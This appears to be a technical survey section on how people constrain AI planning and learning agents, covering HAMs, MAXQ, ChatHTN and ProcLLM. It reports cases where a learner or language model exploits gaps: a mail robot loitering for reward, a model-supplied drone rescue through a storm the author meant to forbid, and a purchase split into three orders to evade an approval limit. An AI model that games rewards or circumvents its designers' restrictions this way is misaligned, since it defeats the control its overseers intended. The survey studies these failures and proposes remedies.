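In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), participants worked on a plan for several language-model agents, drawn as a graph. They found that editing the graph by hand gave them the most control but took the most work. They tended to prefer help from a language model for structural changes such as merging steps. Many made broad changes with written feedback first, then corrected details by hand. Ten of the 13 participants inspected the plan step by step before running it, and one asked for a display of what had changed after each revision.

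Some problems appear only when the agents start work. Users in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) could edit the messages that agents sent one another, and made 24 edits in eight sessions. Plans were often at the wrong level of detail, which left too much for the next agent to interpret. One user saw an agent struggle with a two-part question about a baseball player and removed the second part so that the agent could solve the first. Human-written methods avoid some of these problems because each one ends in actions that the agent can carry out.

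### The operator's load and the first suggestion

Planners who control the decomposition have more decisions to make. Someone planning an evacuation with HICAP starts from over 200 tasks, and each case they select may add more. PASSAT's developers tried to reduce this burden by ranking the decisions on the agenda. *Prioritizing Planning Decisions in Real-World Plan Authoring* describes two ways to rank them. The first gives priority to decisions that would settle the most later ones. The second follows the order people used in earlier sessions, so an inefficient habit could carry over from one session to the next.

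The user may also stop checking and accept the program's first suggestion. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) let people edit a language model's hierarchical plan for everyday tasks and take part in carrying it out, because such plans can be high-quality but aren't guaranteed to be correct. This safeguard works only if people read the plan critically.

HICAP's ranking could encourage the same habit. Before the user answers any questions, every case scores 0, so the order of the list does not reflect the situation. A case with only one question gets a perfect score of 1 if the user's first answer matches it, however many important facts it leaves out, and a user in a hurry could select it at once. Standard procedures are safer in this respect because the user must answer all their questions first. The 2001 experiment simulated a user who always took the top suggestion, but nobody compared this user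 with a careful human planner.

The designer therefore has to choose carefully which decisions to leave to a person. Choosing between helicopters and trucks in the rain suits a person because it depends on judgement that the cases capture poorly. Checking that someone will inspect the evacuees is better left to a program, which can go through all 200 tasks and flag every one that has no unit assigned. In Eastern Exit the staff knew the doctrine and still missed the inspection.

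## Reinforcement learning inside a hand-written program

In HICAP, a person makes the decisions that the written methods leave open. These decisions can also be left to reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring higher rewards. Such an agent can normally try any action at any time, so the designer influences how it pursues its goal only through the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell (1997) let the designer also write a program that settles part of the agent's behaviour and marks the points where it leaves a choice. The agent learns only what to do at these points. Parr and Russell call the programs hierarchies of abstract machines (HAMs) and compare them to the library of methods in an HTN planner.

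In the worlds they had in mind, unlike in the travel example, an action may not have its intended result. They describe such a world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each result of each action, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

### Four types of machine state

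A HAM is a set of machines that can call one another. Each machine moves through its own machine states, which are positions in the program rather than states of the world. Machine states come in four types.

| Type | What happens there |
|---|---|
| Action | The agent carries out an action in the world |
| Call | Another machine runs as a subroutine |
| Choice | The agent picks the next machine state from a list |
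| Stop | The machine ends, and control returns to the machine that called it |

One very small machine repeatedly lets the agent choose between moving right and moving down, which rules out every policy that goes up or left. A machine that allows every action at every step gives ordinary reinforcement learning, while one with no choice states is a fixed program that leaves nothing to learn.

Parr and Russell wrote a HAM for a robot in a maze of hallways with obstacles. At the top level, the robot chooses a direction, and the program leaves out any direction in which the robot's sonar detects a wall. The second level moves the robot along the hallway to the next intersection. When the robot meets an obstacle, it chooses among four strategies, two that back away and two that follow the wall. The third level turns the chosen strategy into individual moves. Following a wall fails when the obstacle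 curves around the robot, while backing away works everywhere but can waste time. Parr and Russell knew these strategies but not which one suited which obstacle, so they made the choice of strategy a choice point.

### Turning program and world into one smaller problem

The program and the world together form a new decision process, which a computer can build as follows:

1. Pair every machine state with every state of the world.
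2. In pairs with an action state, let the action change the world with its usual probabilities and move the machine on.
3. In pairs with a choice state, let each option change only the machine state, with no reward.
4. Drop the pairs that the agent can never reach.
5. Keep only the choice points, and link each one to those that can come next, along with the reward and time in between.

Andre and Russell (2000), in *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, illustrate the saving with a machine that has four states, one of them a choice state, and a world that also has four states. The agent has to make a decision in only two of the 16 pairs of machine state and world state, because it reaches the choice state only after an action that always leaves the world in state 1 or state 4.

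Step 5 loses nothing, because the agent has only one option everywhere else. Every policy for the small problem corresponds to one way of filling in the program, with the same expected reward. Parr and Russell used this to prove that the best policy for the small problem is also the best one the program allows in the original world.

The agent doesn't need to build the small problem in order to learn in it. It keeps a table of estimates Q(c, o), the future reward to expect after taking option o at choice point c. When it reaches the next choice point c′, it corrects the last estimate:

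Q(c, o) ← Q(c, o) + α [r + β V(c′) − Q(c, o)]

Here r is the reward since c, V(c′) is the highest estimate at c′, α sets the size of the correction, and β makes later rewards count for less. In the maze, the only reward is 5 for reaching the goal, and each step multiplies later rewards by 0.999. Suppose the robot takes six actions to back away from an obstacle and reach the next choice point, where the best option has an estimate of 4. The bracket is then the difference between 0.999⁶ × 4 ≈ 3.98 and the old estimate. If the old estimate was 3 and α is 0.5, the new one is about 3.49. Parr and Russell proved that these estimates lead to the best choice at every choice point, provided the agent explores enough and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

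### The maze experiment

The maze has about 3,600 states. Each move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise takes the robot sideways. Parr and Russell tested the program both by calculating a policy from a model of the maze and by having the robot learn one by trial and error.

| | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a policy | 185 seconds, plus 866 to build the smaller problem | 4,544 seconds |
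| Learning steps to reach the same level | 270,000 | 9,000,000 |

Even after 20 million steps, the unrestricted learner did not do as well as the one with the program. In theory it must eventually catch up, since it can do everything the program allows, but the restriction did not hurt the robot's performance during the experiment.

Parr and Russell measured the speedup in only one maze, and they designed the method and wrote the program themselves. Andre and Russell count 37 machines in that program. Parr and Russell say the speedup reflects the knowledge they put in. The hand-coded planners' results in the 2002 competition also reflected the knowledge people had put into them.

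### From machines to ALisp

Much of the maze program's size came from the notation. A HAM needs a separate routine for crossing a room in each direction, and making a robot clean its camera lens whenever it gets dirty requires a check after every state of every machine. Andre and Russell added parameters, memory and interrupts, which cut the maze program to seven machines.

They also wrote a program for a robot that delivers mail, patrols a building for occasional rewards and keeps its battery charged. The program has nine machines, where a plain HAM would need 63. The world has 38,400 states, but the program leaves 7,816 choice points, and the agent has to learn 15,800 values instead of 307,200. It learned far faster than an unrestricted agent.

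The next step was ALisp, which adds choices to the programming language Lisp and so lets authors use recursion and ordinary data structures. Russell, in *Life*, the slides for a 2013 conference talk, gives a complete program for a peasant in a computer game:

- **Top level:** keep choosing between gathering wood and gathering gold.
- **Gather wood:** choose a forest, go there, take wood, go to the base, drop it off.
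- **Gather gold:** choose a mine, go there, take gold, go to the base, drop it off.
- **Go to a place:** until you are there, choose north, south, east, west or no move.

The subtasks are in a fixed order, as in a totally ordered method. The peasant can try to drop wood only at the base, whatever it learns. It learns which resource to gather, where to get it and how to walk there.

### MAXQ and the two kinds of optimality

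MAXQ, which Dietterich developed in the late 1990s, divides the learning as well as the program into subtasks. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* uses the example of a taxi on a grid of 25 squares, which must fetch a passenger from one of four places and take them to another. The reward is −1 for each action, 20 for a delivery and −10 for an illegal pickup or drop-off. The programmer defines a subtask for fetching the passenger, one for delivering them, and one for driving to a given place, which the other two share. Each subtask has a test for when it is over, a list of the actions and subtasks it may use and, optionally, an extra reward that marks some endings as better than others.

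The agent learns a separate policy for each subtask, and the value of an option splits into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the expected reward while carrying out a, and C(i, s, a) is the expected reward for finishing subtask i after a. In one of Dietterich's examples, the taxi is one square from the passenger, who is seven squares from the destination. Driving to the passenger earns −1, picking them up earns −1, and the rest of the job earns 20 − 8 = 12, for a total of 10. Someone inspecting the agent can see how much each level of the task contributes to the estimate.

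When an agent learns subtasks separately, we need to distinguish two kinds of optimal policy. A **hierarchically optimal** policy earns the most reward of all the policies that the program allows. In a **recursively optimal** policy, each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Dietterich illustrates the difference with a two-door example, and the following example adds a third route to it.

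A robot has to reach a goal in the next room, and each step gives a reward of −1. The lower door is one step away, and the goal is six steps beyond it. The upper door is three steps away, and the goal is two steps beyond it. The robot could also reach the goal in three steps by cutting through a storeroom. The program has two subtasks, leaving the room by a door and then going to the goal, and never sends the robot into the storeroom.

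| Policy | Route | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best without a program | Storeroom, 3 steps | −3 |
| Hierarchically optimal | Upper door, 3 + 2 steps | −5 |
| Recursively optimal | Lower door, 1 + 6 steps | −7 |

The recursively optimal robot takes the lower door because it optimizes only the subtask of leaving the room, and that door is the quickest way out. A HAM learner comes to take the upper door because its estimates include everything that follows a choice.

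Restricting the robot to doors lowers the reward by 2 units, but the restriction may have a benefit that the reward leaves out. For example, the author may have kept the robot out of the storeroom because it is full of glassware, while the reward counts only steps. The other 2 units, lost between the upper and the lower door, give the author no extra control, because the program allows both routes. They are lost because the robot learns a single policy for leaving the room, without reference to the goal. It can reuse that policy wherever the goal is, whereas a HAM learner has to learn a different way out for each goal.

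The author can close the second gap by attaching extra rewards of −2 and −6 to the two doors. The subtask then compares −3 − 2 = −5 with −1 − 6 = −7 and picks the upper door. But the author has to know how the rest of the task will go to choose these rewards, and the rewards will be wrong if the goal moves.

Mistakes in defining a subtask, which Dietterich found easy to make, can lose much more than 2 units. Suppose the subtask in the second room also counts as finished when the robot leaves that room. From most positions a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot steps back out to finish the subtask, enters again and repeats this forever.

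He measured the gap on a "fickle" version of the taxi problem, in which the passenger changes destination with probability 0.3 soon after the ride begins. A taxi already committed to driving to the old destination responds late. When its subtasks ignored irrelevant facts, MAXQ reached the best hierarchical policy in about 40,000 steps. Ordinary learning took roughly twice as long to reach that level but then reached the unrestricted optimum. When the subtasks ignored nothing, MAXQ was slower than ordinary learning, so the hierarchy alone did not produce the speedup.

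Dietterich recovered the lost reward by letting the trained taxi agent choose again from the top of the hierarchy after every action. This suits a designer who used the hierarchy only to speed up learning, but not one who wanted each subtask finished once started, because the agent can now abandon any subtask halfway.

MAXQ also gives the programmer less control over procedure than a HAM does. Bai and Russell (2017) point out in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines by Leveraging Internal Transitions* that a MAXQ subtask lists what the agent may use and leaves the order to learning. Russell's slides liken MAXQ to an HTN hierarchy, but in this respect it is closer to the goal networks of Shivashankar and colleagues. A HAM can make paying the driver a fixed step, while MAXQ, like those networks, needs an added "fare paid" fact to require it.

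### What the guarantee covers

An agent that learns inside a HAM or an ALisp program attempts only what the program allows. This is true from the first trial, while the agent still chooses badly, and even if the reward is wrong. For a HAM in a finite world with known probabilities, the author can check for forbidden actions before learning starts by searching the reachable pairs of machine state and world state, much as a planner can search a set of methods treated as a grammar. The original HAMs suit this search because a machine may not call itself, even indirectly.

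The guarantee covers only the actions an agent attempts, though, not their outcomes. In a maze where moves can slip sideways, a robot that chooses only right or down will sometimes go up.

The guarantee also does not determine which of the permitted behaviours the agent will learn. The mail robot's designers were surprised when it learned to wait in the mail room when there was no mail, instead of patrolling four locations as they had assumed it would. Waiting earned the highest reward because late mail was penalised. The program still called the navigation routine with a location to travel to, but the routine's steps included choices, and the agent learned to choose so that it stayed where it was. The program permitted every one of these actions, because a routine's name does not constrain a learner any more than it constrains an HTN planner.

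Andre and Russell then tightened the program to forbid loitering. The robot travelled as intended but received less reward. They drew from this a cycle in which designers look at what the agent has learned, adjust the program, and train again. The cycle depends on that inspection, and the learned part is much harder to read than the written part. A reader can follow nine machines on paper, but the learned choices are stored in 15,800 numbers that rank the options by expected reward, with no record of the reasons for the ranking. The designers could explain the loitering because they knew the rewards and could work out why waiting increased the reward.

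### Larger programs and learned programs

In the slides *A few synthesizers and their algorithms* (2011), Bodik writes that programmers take months to build a decent computer opponent for a game, while with a partial program in ALisp they supply a skeleton and learning fills in the details. *Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Marthi, Russell and colleagues, 2005) extended ALisp to agents that control many bodies at once and applied it to a complex computer game. Each peasant runs its own copy of the gathering program. Peasants learn poorly from a single shared reward, because one who stands idle while another delivers gold gets the same credit. The remedy described in Russell's slides is to split the reward so that each peasant's estimates depend on its own deliveries and collisions.

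In 2017, Bai and Russell reported the first use of HAMs in what they call a very complex domain, Keepaway, a part of simulated robot soccer in which one team tries to hold on to the ball. *Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Keepaway* (Bai, Russell and Chen, 2017) describes a program written from the point of view of one player, with a copy run for each player. Positions in Keepaway vary continuously, so a table can't list them all. The learner can instead use a function, now usually a neural network, that estimates values for situations it has never met. The program restricts the learner as much as before, but the proof that learning finds the best permitted policy was for tables.

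Russell's talk left open where the programs should come from, and much of the later work has tried to automate writing them. *Automatic formation of the structure of abstract machines in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2018) builds the machines automatically by grouping similar states. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey, connects HAMs to systems that use neural networks to help search for programs, and to others in which a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data, produces the program. Some researchers divide a trained neural network into reusable subprograms.

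These systems keep the form of a HAM, but the computer now supplies the structure that a person used to write. The agent still cannot act outside its program. This limits it to ways of pursuing its goals that a person would accept only if the program is short enough to read and somebody reads it before the agent runs it.

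## ChatHTN: a language model fills in missing methods

A designer who can't write every method can have a language model supply some of them. In the later version of HICAP, the planner SHOP could hand a task to a person when its own methods ran out. Two of HICAP's developers, Héctor Muñoz-Avila and David Aha, have since helped build ChatHTN, a planner that sends such tasks to ChatGPT. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025) wanted to spare designers from covering every situation in advance and to use the plans that language models produce, which are often plausible but sometimes wrong. ChatHTN therefore checks whatever the model returns, and the designer's control depends on what those checks cover.

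### Filling a gap

ChatHTN takes tasks in the same order as SHOP. The author supplies operators, methods and annotated tasks, so every compound task has stated preconditions and effects. When the planner reaches a compound task, it follows these steps:

1. Try each method whose conditions hold in the current state.
2. If none of them leads to a plan, send ChatGPT the task with its preconditions and effects, the operators and the current state, and request a breakdown into steps.
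3. Send the answer back and request the same steps as a list of operator names with specific objects filled in.
4. Put these actions on the task list in place of the task and continue planning.

The prompts tell ChatGPT not to invent operators, but they don't include the author's methods. They therefore describe what a truck or drone can do and what result the author wants, but give no example of how the author would do a similar job.

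In step 2, the planner queries the model when the author has forgotten a method, but also when the author's methods lead to a dead end or when the author has deliberately given them conditions that don't hold. In one test, the researchers left every method in place but made the problem unsolvable. ChatHTN still queried the model three or four times in each domain before it reported failure.

If the model's answer includes an action that is impossible when the planner reaches it, the planner backtracks, as any HTN planner would. But the actions may all be possible and still not achieve the task. To catch this, ChatHTN adds a verifier task after the steps. The verifier is an action that changes nothing and whose preconditions are the compound task's declared effects, so the planner can continue only if those effects hold.

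HTN-MAKER put the same check at the end of its learned methods. ChatHTN also applies it to hand-written methods, because Muñoz-Avila and colleagues were surprised to find that methods that always worked correctly together could produce wrong plans once ChatGPT had supplied some of the other steps.

### Maria and John

*Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) extends ChatHTN to learn from the model's answers. In its example, a drone searches a disaster area and carries survivors, one at a time, to a safe haven. Two survivors, Maria and John, are at a location called Zulu. The hand-written methods break the search down as far as "rescue Maria", but there is no method for a rescue, so the planner queries ChatGPT, which returns the first four steps below. The preconditions and effects are simplified.

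| Step | Action | Preconditions | Makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fly the drone from the safe haven to Zulu | The drone is at the safe haven | The drone is at Zulu |
| 2 | Pick up Maria at Zulu | The drone and Maria are at Zulu | Maria is on board |
| 3 | Fly the drone from Zulu to the safe haven | The drone is at Zulu | The drone is at the safe haven |
| 4 | Drop Maria at the safe haven | Maria is on board, and the drone is at the safe haven | Maria is at the safe haven |
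| Verifier | None | Maria is at the safe haven | Nothing |

Once the verifier succeeds, the program turns the four actions into a method. It finds the method's conditions by goal regression, as HTN-MAKER does, and replaces Maria, Zulu and the drone with variables. With the operators in the table, two conditions remain: the survivor is at the location, and a drone is at the safe haven. Both hold for John, since the drone is back at the safe haven after Maria's rescue, so the planner uses the new method for him without another query.

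HTN-MAKER would have learned a chain of small methods from this sequence, but this program stores the whole sequence as one method. That works for a single rescue. But for the larger task of rescuing everyone at a location, a method learned at a location with two survivors only handles two, so a location with three requires a new query.

### What the guarantee says

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call ChatHTN sound, and they define the term precisely. Suppose the user gives the planner compound tasks t₁, …, tₙ in an initial state s₀, and it returns a plan. The plan then splits into consecutive parts π₁, …, πₙ such that, for every i:

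- πᵢ is executable in state sᵢ₋₁ and leads to state sᵢ
- eff(tᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ

Here eff(tᵢ) is the set of facts the author declared as effects of tᵢ. In other words, every action is possible when its turn comes, and each task's declared effects hold when the task ends, though a later task may undo them.

The guarantee applies only to plans that ChatHTN returns, and the planner may miss a plan that exists. Steps from the model sometimes led the planner into endless loops, so it now abandons a branch when the same task comes up again in the same state. ChatGPT also gives different answers to the same request, so ChatHTN can fail on a problem and solve it on the next attempt.

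The definition doesn't restrict which actions πᵢ contains, which matters for controlling how the agent reaches its goals. In ordinary HTN planning, those actions have to come from the author's methods. When ChatGPT fills in a task, ChatHTN accepts any executable sequence of actions that produces the declared effects. This is how classical planning defines a solution, with the task's effects as the goal. The author still decides what counts as a completed rescue, but ChatGPT chooses the actions that carry it out.

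ChatHTN gives whoever writes the methods less control than most forms of task insertion do. A planner that inserts actions must still include every step of some method, while ChatGPT's answer can replace the method altogether.

### A rescue in a storm

The hand-written search method in Xu and Muñoz-Avila's domain sends the drone only to locations with clear weather. In this constructed example, the author has also written a rescue method with this condition, because a drone with a person on board could crash in a storm. The operators include nothing about the weather. A survivor named Ana has phoned from a location called Yankee, where there is a storm, and the user gives the planner the task of rescuing her.

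An ordinary HTN planner would find that the rescue method doesn't apply and report failure. The user could then wait for the storm to pass or send a boat. ChatHTN queries the model instead, and the model may well return the same four actions as for Maria, with the names changed. The drone is at the safe haven and Ana is at Yankee, so every precondition holds. At the end Ana is at the safe haven, so the verifier succeeds too. ChatHTN returns a plan the author's condition was meant to exclude, because it treats a deliberate restriction like a missing method.

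Learning makes the problem worse, because the program stores the new method and the planner can use it the next time without querying the model. The method has no weather condition, for the same reason that HTN-MAKER's walking method had no distance limit, so it applies to rescuing anyone in any weather. Even Maria's rescue, on a clear day, would produce a method with this fault.

A more capable model might account for the storm, since the weather is part of the state it receives. But the prompt calls for a complete decomposition and doesn't include the option of leaving the task undone. The author would also be relying on the model's judgement in place of a written condition.

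The office assistant in the purchasing example could go wrong in the same way. With the repaired methods and no manager in the office, an ordinary planner finds no plan for buying supplies costing 1,200. If the task's only declared effect is that the office has its supplies, ChatHTN would accept a plan from the model that splits the purchase into three orders of 400.

### How often the model fills the gap correctly

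The first tests of ChatHTN used one problem in each of three domains: logistics, a household robot, and search and rescue. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues removed either one method or all the methods for one task, and gave ChatHTN five attempts at each problem. It found a plan in every test but sometimes needed several attempts. It needed all five when one of the methods for the top-level delivery task was missing. In some tests it never queried the language model, because the missing method covered only cases such as a task that was already done.

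Xu and Muñoz-Avila ran a larger study to find out whether learning helps. They wrote complete sets of methods for two domains, eight for logistics and nine for search and rescue, and generated ten random problems for each domain. They then removed one method at a time and ran every problem three times with learning and three times without, for a total of 240 runs of each version in logistics and 270 in search and rescue. Each logistics problem involved moving five packages among three cities, with plans of about 50 to 80 actions. In each rescue problem, one drone had to save five survivors, which took about 20 to 50 actions. The program deleted its learned methods after each problem, so it could benefit from them only within that problem.

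Learning consistently reduced the number of queries, and ChatHTN solved at least as many problems with learning as without it, often more. Xu and Muñoz-Avila show the averages in bar charts and don't list the values. They attribute the higher success rate to making fewer queries, since each one can return a wrong answer. For example, if the model gets 80% of rescues right and one wrong answer ruins the plan, five separate queries for five survivors would all succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A planner that queries once and reuses the answer would succeed 80% of the time.

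Both versions did worst when the top-level method was missing. ChatGPT then had to write the whole plan at once, and a single mistake among dozens of actions was enough to make the plan fail.

Both studies used GPT-4-turbo, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. Current models are far more capable and would probably fail less often, so the success rates are out of date. The verifier would still accept the flight through the storm, because that plan achieves the declared effect.

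### Learning a whole set of methods

In October 2026, Xu and Muñoz-Avila went further and started with no methods. A person supplies only operators and annotated tasks. A new version of the planner, ChatHTN+, also lets the model's answers include compound tasks, so the planner can learn a hierarchy with several levels.

Learning on demand now often fails, because the model has to break down the largest task first. Its answer may look reasonable and still lead to a dead end many steps later. The planner then has to backtrack one step at a time, with new queries on the way, until it reaches the original mistake. Xu and Muñoz-Avila therefore prepare a curriculum, a series of training problems that starts with simple tasks:

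1. Generate a small random problem and have a language model solve it. The model returns the actions, the compound tasks, and which stretch of actions accomplishes each task.
2. Simulate the actions, and discard the solution if one of them is impossible or the main task's effects don't hold at the end.
3. Turn each compound task in the solution into a training problem, beginning with the lowest level of the hierarchy.

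For a parcel going to another city, the training problems are the truck journey to the airport, the flight, the second truck journey, and finally the whole delivery. By the time ChatHTN+ reaches the delivery, it already has methods for the journeys.

The researchers compared this approach with learning on demand and with a curriculum written by an expert. They used four domains: transport, search and rescue, a factory, and "Mystery", which is the transport domain with its vocabulary replaced by unrelated words. With a limit of 30 prompts, learning on demand failed on the medium and large problems in the factory and Mystery domains. ChatHTN+ learned most of the methods it needed from the automatic curriculum and the rest during the test. With the expert's curriculum, it had nothing left to learn during the test. In the two simpler domains, preparing the automatic curriculum used more tokens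 than it saved.

The model writes every method in this system, so no hand-written method can include a condition about the weather. An author who wants that rule has to put it in the operators or the task definitions. The check on the training solutions doesn't enforce the rule because, like the verifier, it tests only whether the actions are possible and whether the main task's effects hold.

### Models that write the whole domain

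A language model can also write the operators and task definitions that ChatHTN uses for its checks. Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash translate 2,270 planning problems from English into planner files, once in PDDL and once in HDDL.

| | Classical (PDDL) | Hierarchical (HDDL) |
|---|---|---|
| Output followed the requested format | 757 (33%) | 903 (40%) |
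| Planner could load the files | 461 (20%) | 30 (1.3%) |
| Planner found a plan | 401 (18%) | 17 (0.75%) |

The English descriptions contained actions and goals but no hierarchy, so the model had to create one. It had only one attempt and could not correct errors.

Systems that add checks or earlier examples have done much better, although their tests differ too much to compare directly. *Enhancing HTN planning with large language models and case-based retrieval* (2025), a thesis from the University of Stuttgart, describes a program that reuses stored domains, validates new ones, and produced plans for over 87% of 425 tasks. Schwaab and Pereira had models translate classical problems into hierarchical ones, with success rates of up to 100%, depending on the set-up. Jacopin and Takahashi, in *Multi-Pass LLM Compilation for HTN Domain Authoring*, split the work into three stages with a check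 after each. Their output passed every quality test, compared with about 48% without the stages, but they used only one test case and three runs per configuration.

Newer models still have trouble with less familiar domains. In *Learning HTNs from Visual Demonstration with Vision-Language Models*, La, Mahadevan and colleagues gave GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro a set of operators and, in most configurations, pictures of someone doing the task. The domains the models wrote did well at stacking blocks, a standard planning problem that the models had probably seen in training. They did much worse at Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, where 63 of 141 domains solved no test problems. In 30 of the 63, the methods left out at least one action, most often putting an item down on a table, which the cooks must do to pass things to each other. Giving the models a list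 of compound tasks chosen by people significantly improved the results on the basic and intermediate Overcooked problems.

Most of these success rates measure whether a planner found a plan, which doesn't show that the domain describes the intended task. Puerta-Merino and colleagues describe a method for moving a block to the table that leaves out lifting it off the stack. The planner still returns a plan, much as it did for the taxi method without a ride. They consider it an open problem to check automatically whether a generated domain matches the task. A person can check a domain by reading it, but La and colleagues found that this becomes impractical as the number of generated domains grows.

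### Returning the choice of means to the author

Stricter effects for the rescue task wouldn't by themselves prevent Ana's flight, because the verifier checks only the final state, in which Ana is safe and there is a storm at Yankee, however she travelled. The flight operator would also have to record that the drone had flown through a storm, so that the rescue could require the absence of that record. It is easier to make clear weather a precondition of the flight operator. ChatHTN would then reject the flight whether it came from the model or from a method. This is the most reliable way to enforce a rule that the author has thought of and can express as facts. It doesn't help with rules that nobody has thought to write down, which hand-written methods often follow anyway.

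A person could also review each new method before the program stores it. Xu and Muñoz-Avila mention the STARS system, in which a program analyses and repairs a language model's plans before a person confirms them. Ana's rescue would be hard to review, though, because the four steps and two conditions all look sensible and the fault is a missing condition. The program could help by showing the reviewer the author's own rescue method and the reason it didn't apply, which was the weather at Yankee. The review would also have to happen before anyone carries out the first plan, since that plan already contains the flight. A program that learns a separate method for each number of survivors would give the reviewer many near-duplicates to read.

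A third remedy is to limit the tasks for which the model may supply methods. The author could mark each compound task as open or closed, much as FAPE lets authors mark actions that may appear only where a task calls for them. If rescues were closed and deliveries of supplies open, ChatHTN would report failure for Ana and still find new ways to deliver blankets. Alternatively, the program could query the model only for tasks that have no methods, which would require no marks. This would block the query about Ana, because the author had written a rescue method. But if nobody had written one, the program could learn a method from Maria's rescue and use it for Ana in the storm.

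The designer can also restrict what the model may change. Meneguzzi and colleagues had language models write only search heuristics, so the models couldn't affect which plans count as solutions. Lutalo and Bercher, in *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars*, gave a model slightly more freedom. A person supplies a plan that the methods should allow but don't, and the model may only insert actions into existing methods until they produce that plan. Lutalo and Bercher replaced all the names with numbers and letters, so the model had to work from the structure alone, and a parser checked the result. OpenAI's o4-mini repaired 145 of 156 damaged domains, while two versions of an earlier technique without a language model repaired 76 and 57.

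Here the means come from the person who supplied the plan, and the model only works out where the missing steps belong. But a step that the model inserts into a method also appears in every other plan that uses the method, and the parser checks only the supplied plan.

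## ProcLLM: hand-written task networks for language-model agents

ChatHTN queries a language model when it has no hand-written method for a task. In ProcLLM, from the US Naval Research Laboratory, a language model instead carries out the tasks in a hand-written network, one at a time. In *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025) examined whether this helps models with jobs that take many steps, where they often lose track of what they have done.

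### One subtask at a time

The agent works in a folder of files. It can read the user's request and descriptions of the problem and any tools. It can write to a notes file, an answer file and, for some problems, a Python program that runs automatically after every change. Each prompt to the model contains the notes, its previous response, its last ten commands and the output of the latest one. Anything the agent read earlier is missing from the prompt unless the agent copied it into the notes.

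A method in ProcLLM names a task, lists its subtasks in a fixed order, describes the intended effect in plain English and lists the files that should show whether the effect holds. The system then works as follows:

1. Take the first task on the list. If it has subtasks, put them in front of it, and continue until the first task has none left to do.
2. Build a prompt from the notes, the recent output, and the task and its effect.
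3. Let the model choose one action: read a file, write to one, add to one, or request a check.
4. For a check, send the effect and the listed files to a second model call, which judges whether the effect holds.
5. If it does, remove the task and go back to step 1. If it doesn't, add the verifier's comments to the next prompt and continue with the same task.

The run ends when the list is empty or after 100 rounds.

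The top task for planning a trip has four subtasks: take notes on the request, choose a departing flight, choose a returning flight and choose a hotel. Choosing the departing flight has one subtask of its own, understanding the flight-search tool. In one example, the agent plans a trip from Detroit to San Diego. It records how the search tool works, passes the check on that subtask, and writes a short program that finds flight F3528556 for $720. It then has to put the flight number and price in its notes, because the verifier checks for them there.

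### Gains on four kinds of problem

Hsiao and colleagues compared agents given a hand-written network with agents given a single task describing the end result. They used GPT-oss, a pair of OpenAI models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. Separate hand-written programs checked the final answers.

The travel problems came from an existing benchmark that was too hard for the models, so the researchers reduced it to 43 single-destination trips with two flights and a hotel. In 20 recipe problems, the agent had to use two database search functions to find a dish it could make from a list of ingredients.

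| Problem | Model | Without network | With network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, first flight correct | GPT-oss-120b | 0% | 81% |
| Travel, both flights correct | GPT-oss-120b | 0% | 60% |
| Travel, flights and hotel correct | GPT-oss-120b | 0% | 40% |
| Travel, first flight correct | Nemotron | 2% | 53% |
| Travel, both flights correct | Nemotron | 0% | 42% |
| Travel, flights and hotel correct | Nemotron | 0% | 12% |
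| Recipes | GPT-oss-120b | 0% | 25% |
| Recipes | Nemotron | 50% | 80% |

The recipe gains were five and six problems out of 20, so their exact size is uncertain. Without a task network, GPT-oss-120b answered the recipe questions quickly but got them all wrong, possibly because it skipped the database and treated the request as an ordinary question.

The other two tests were block stacking, with three to nine blocks, and a game in which the agent moves units to surround a location. In block stacking, GPT-oss-120b still succeeded 70% of the time with the network and less than 5% of the time without it. The 20-billion-parameter model with the network clearly beat the 120-billion-parameter model without it, both in block stacking and in the game when each group had ten units and the agent had to place six at each of three neighbouring locations.

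### Why the steps help

Hsiao and colleagues explain the gains with a simple inequality. If a job splits into independent subtasks κ₀, …, κₙ₋₁, splitting it helps when

P(whole job) < P(κ₀) × P(κ₁) × … × P(κₙ₋₁)

ProcLLM assumes that a model working on one subtask has a simpler context and therefore chooses the right action more often. Most of the expected benefit depends on this assumption. Suppose a job takes 20 actions and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It completes the job 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time, and splitting the job into four subtasks of five actions doesn't change that. If the simpler context raises the reliability of each action to 98%, the model completes the job about 67% of the time.

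Frequent checks could help even if each action's reliability stayed at 95%. A subtask of five actions would succeed 77% of the time. If a verifier caught every failure and the agent could retry each subtask once, this would rise to 95%, and the whole job would succeed 81% of the time. Checking the job only at the end and retrying it once would give 59%. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) lists error correction and decomposition among the possible reasons why an outside workflow helps even strong models.

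Neither explanation fits the most striking failure of the unaided GPT-oss-120b. It alternated between reading the request and the problem description until its 100 rounds ran out. It took no notes, so each file it opened replaced the one before, leaving it with too little context rather than too much. ProcLLM's prompts also don't hide anything from the agent during a subtask, since they all have the same layout and include all the notes. Only the verifier receives a smaller selection of files.

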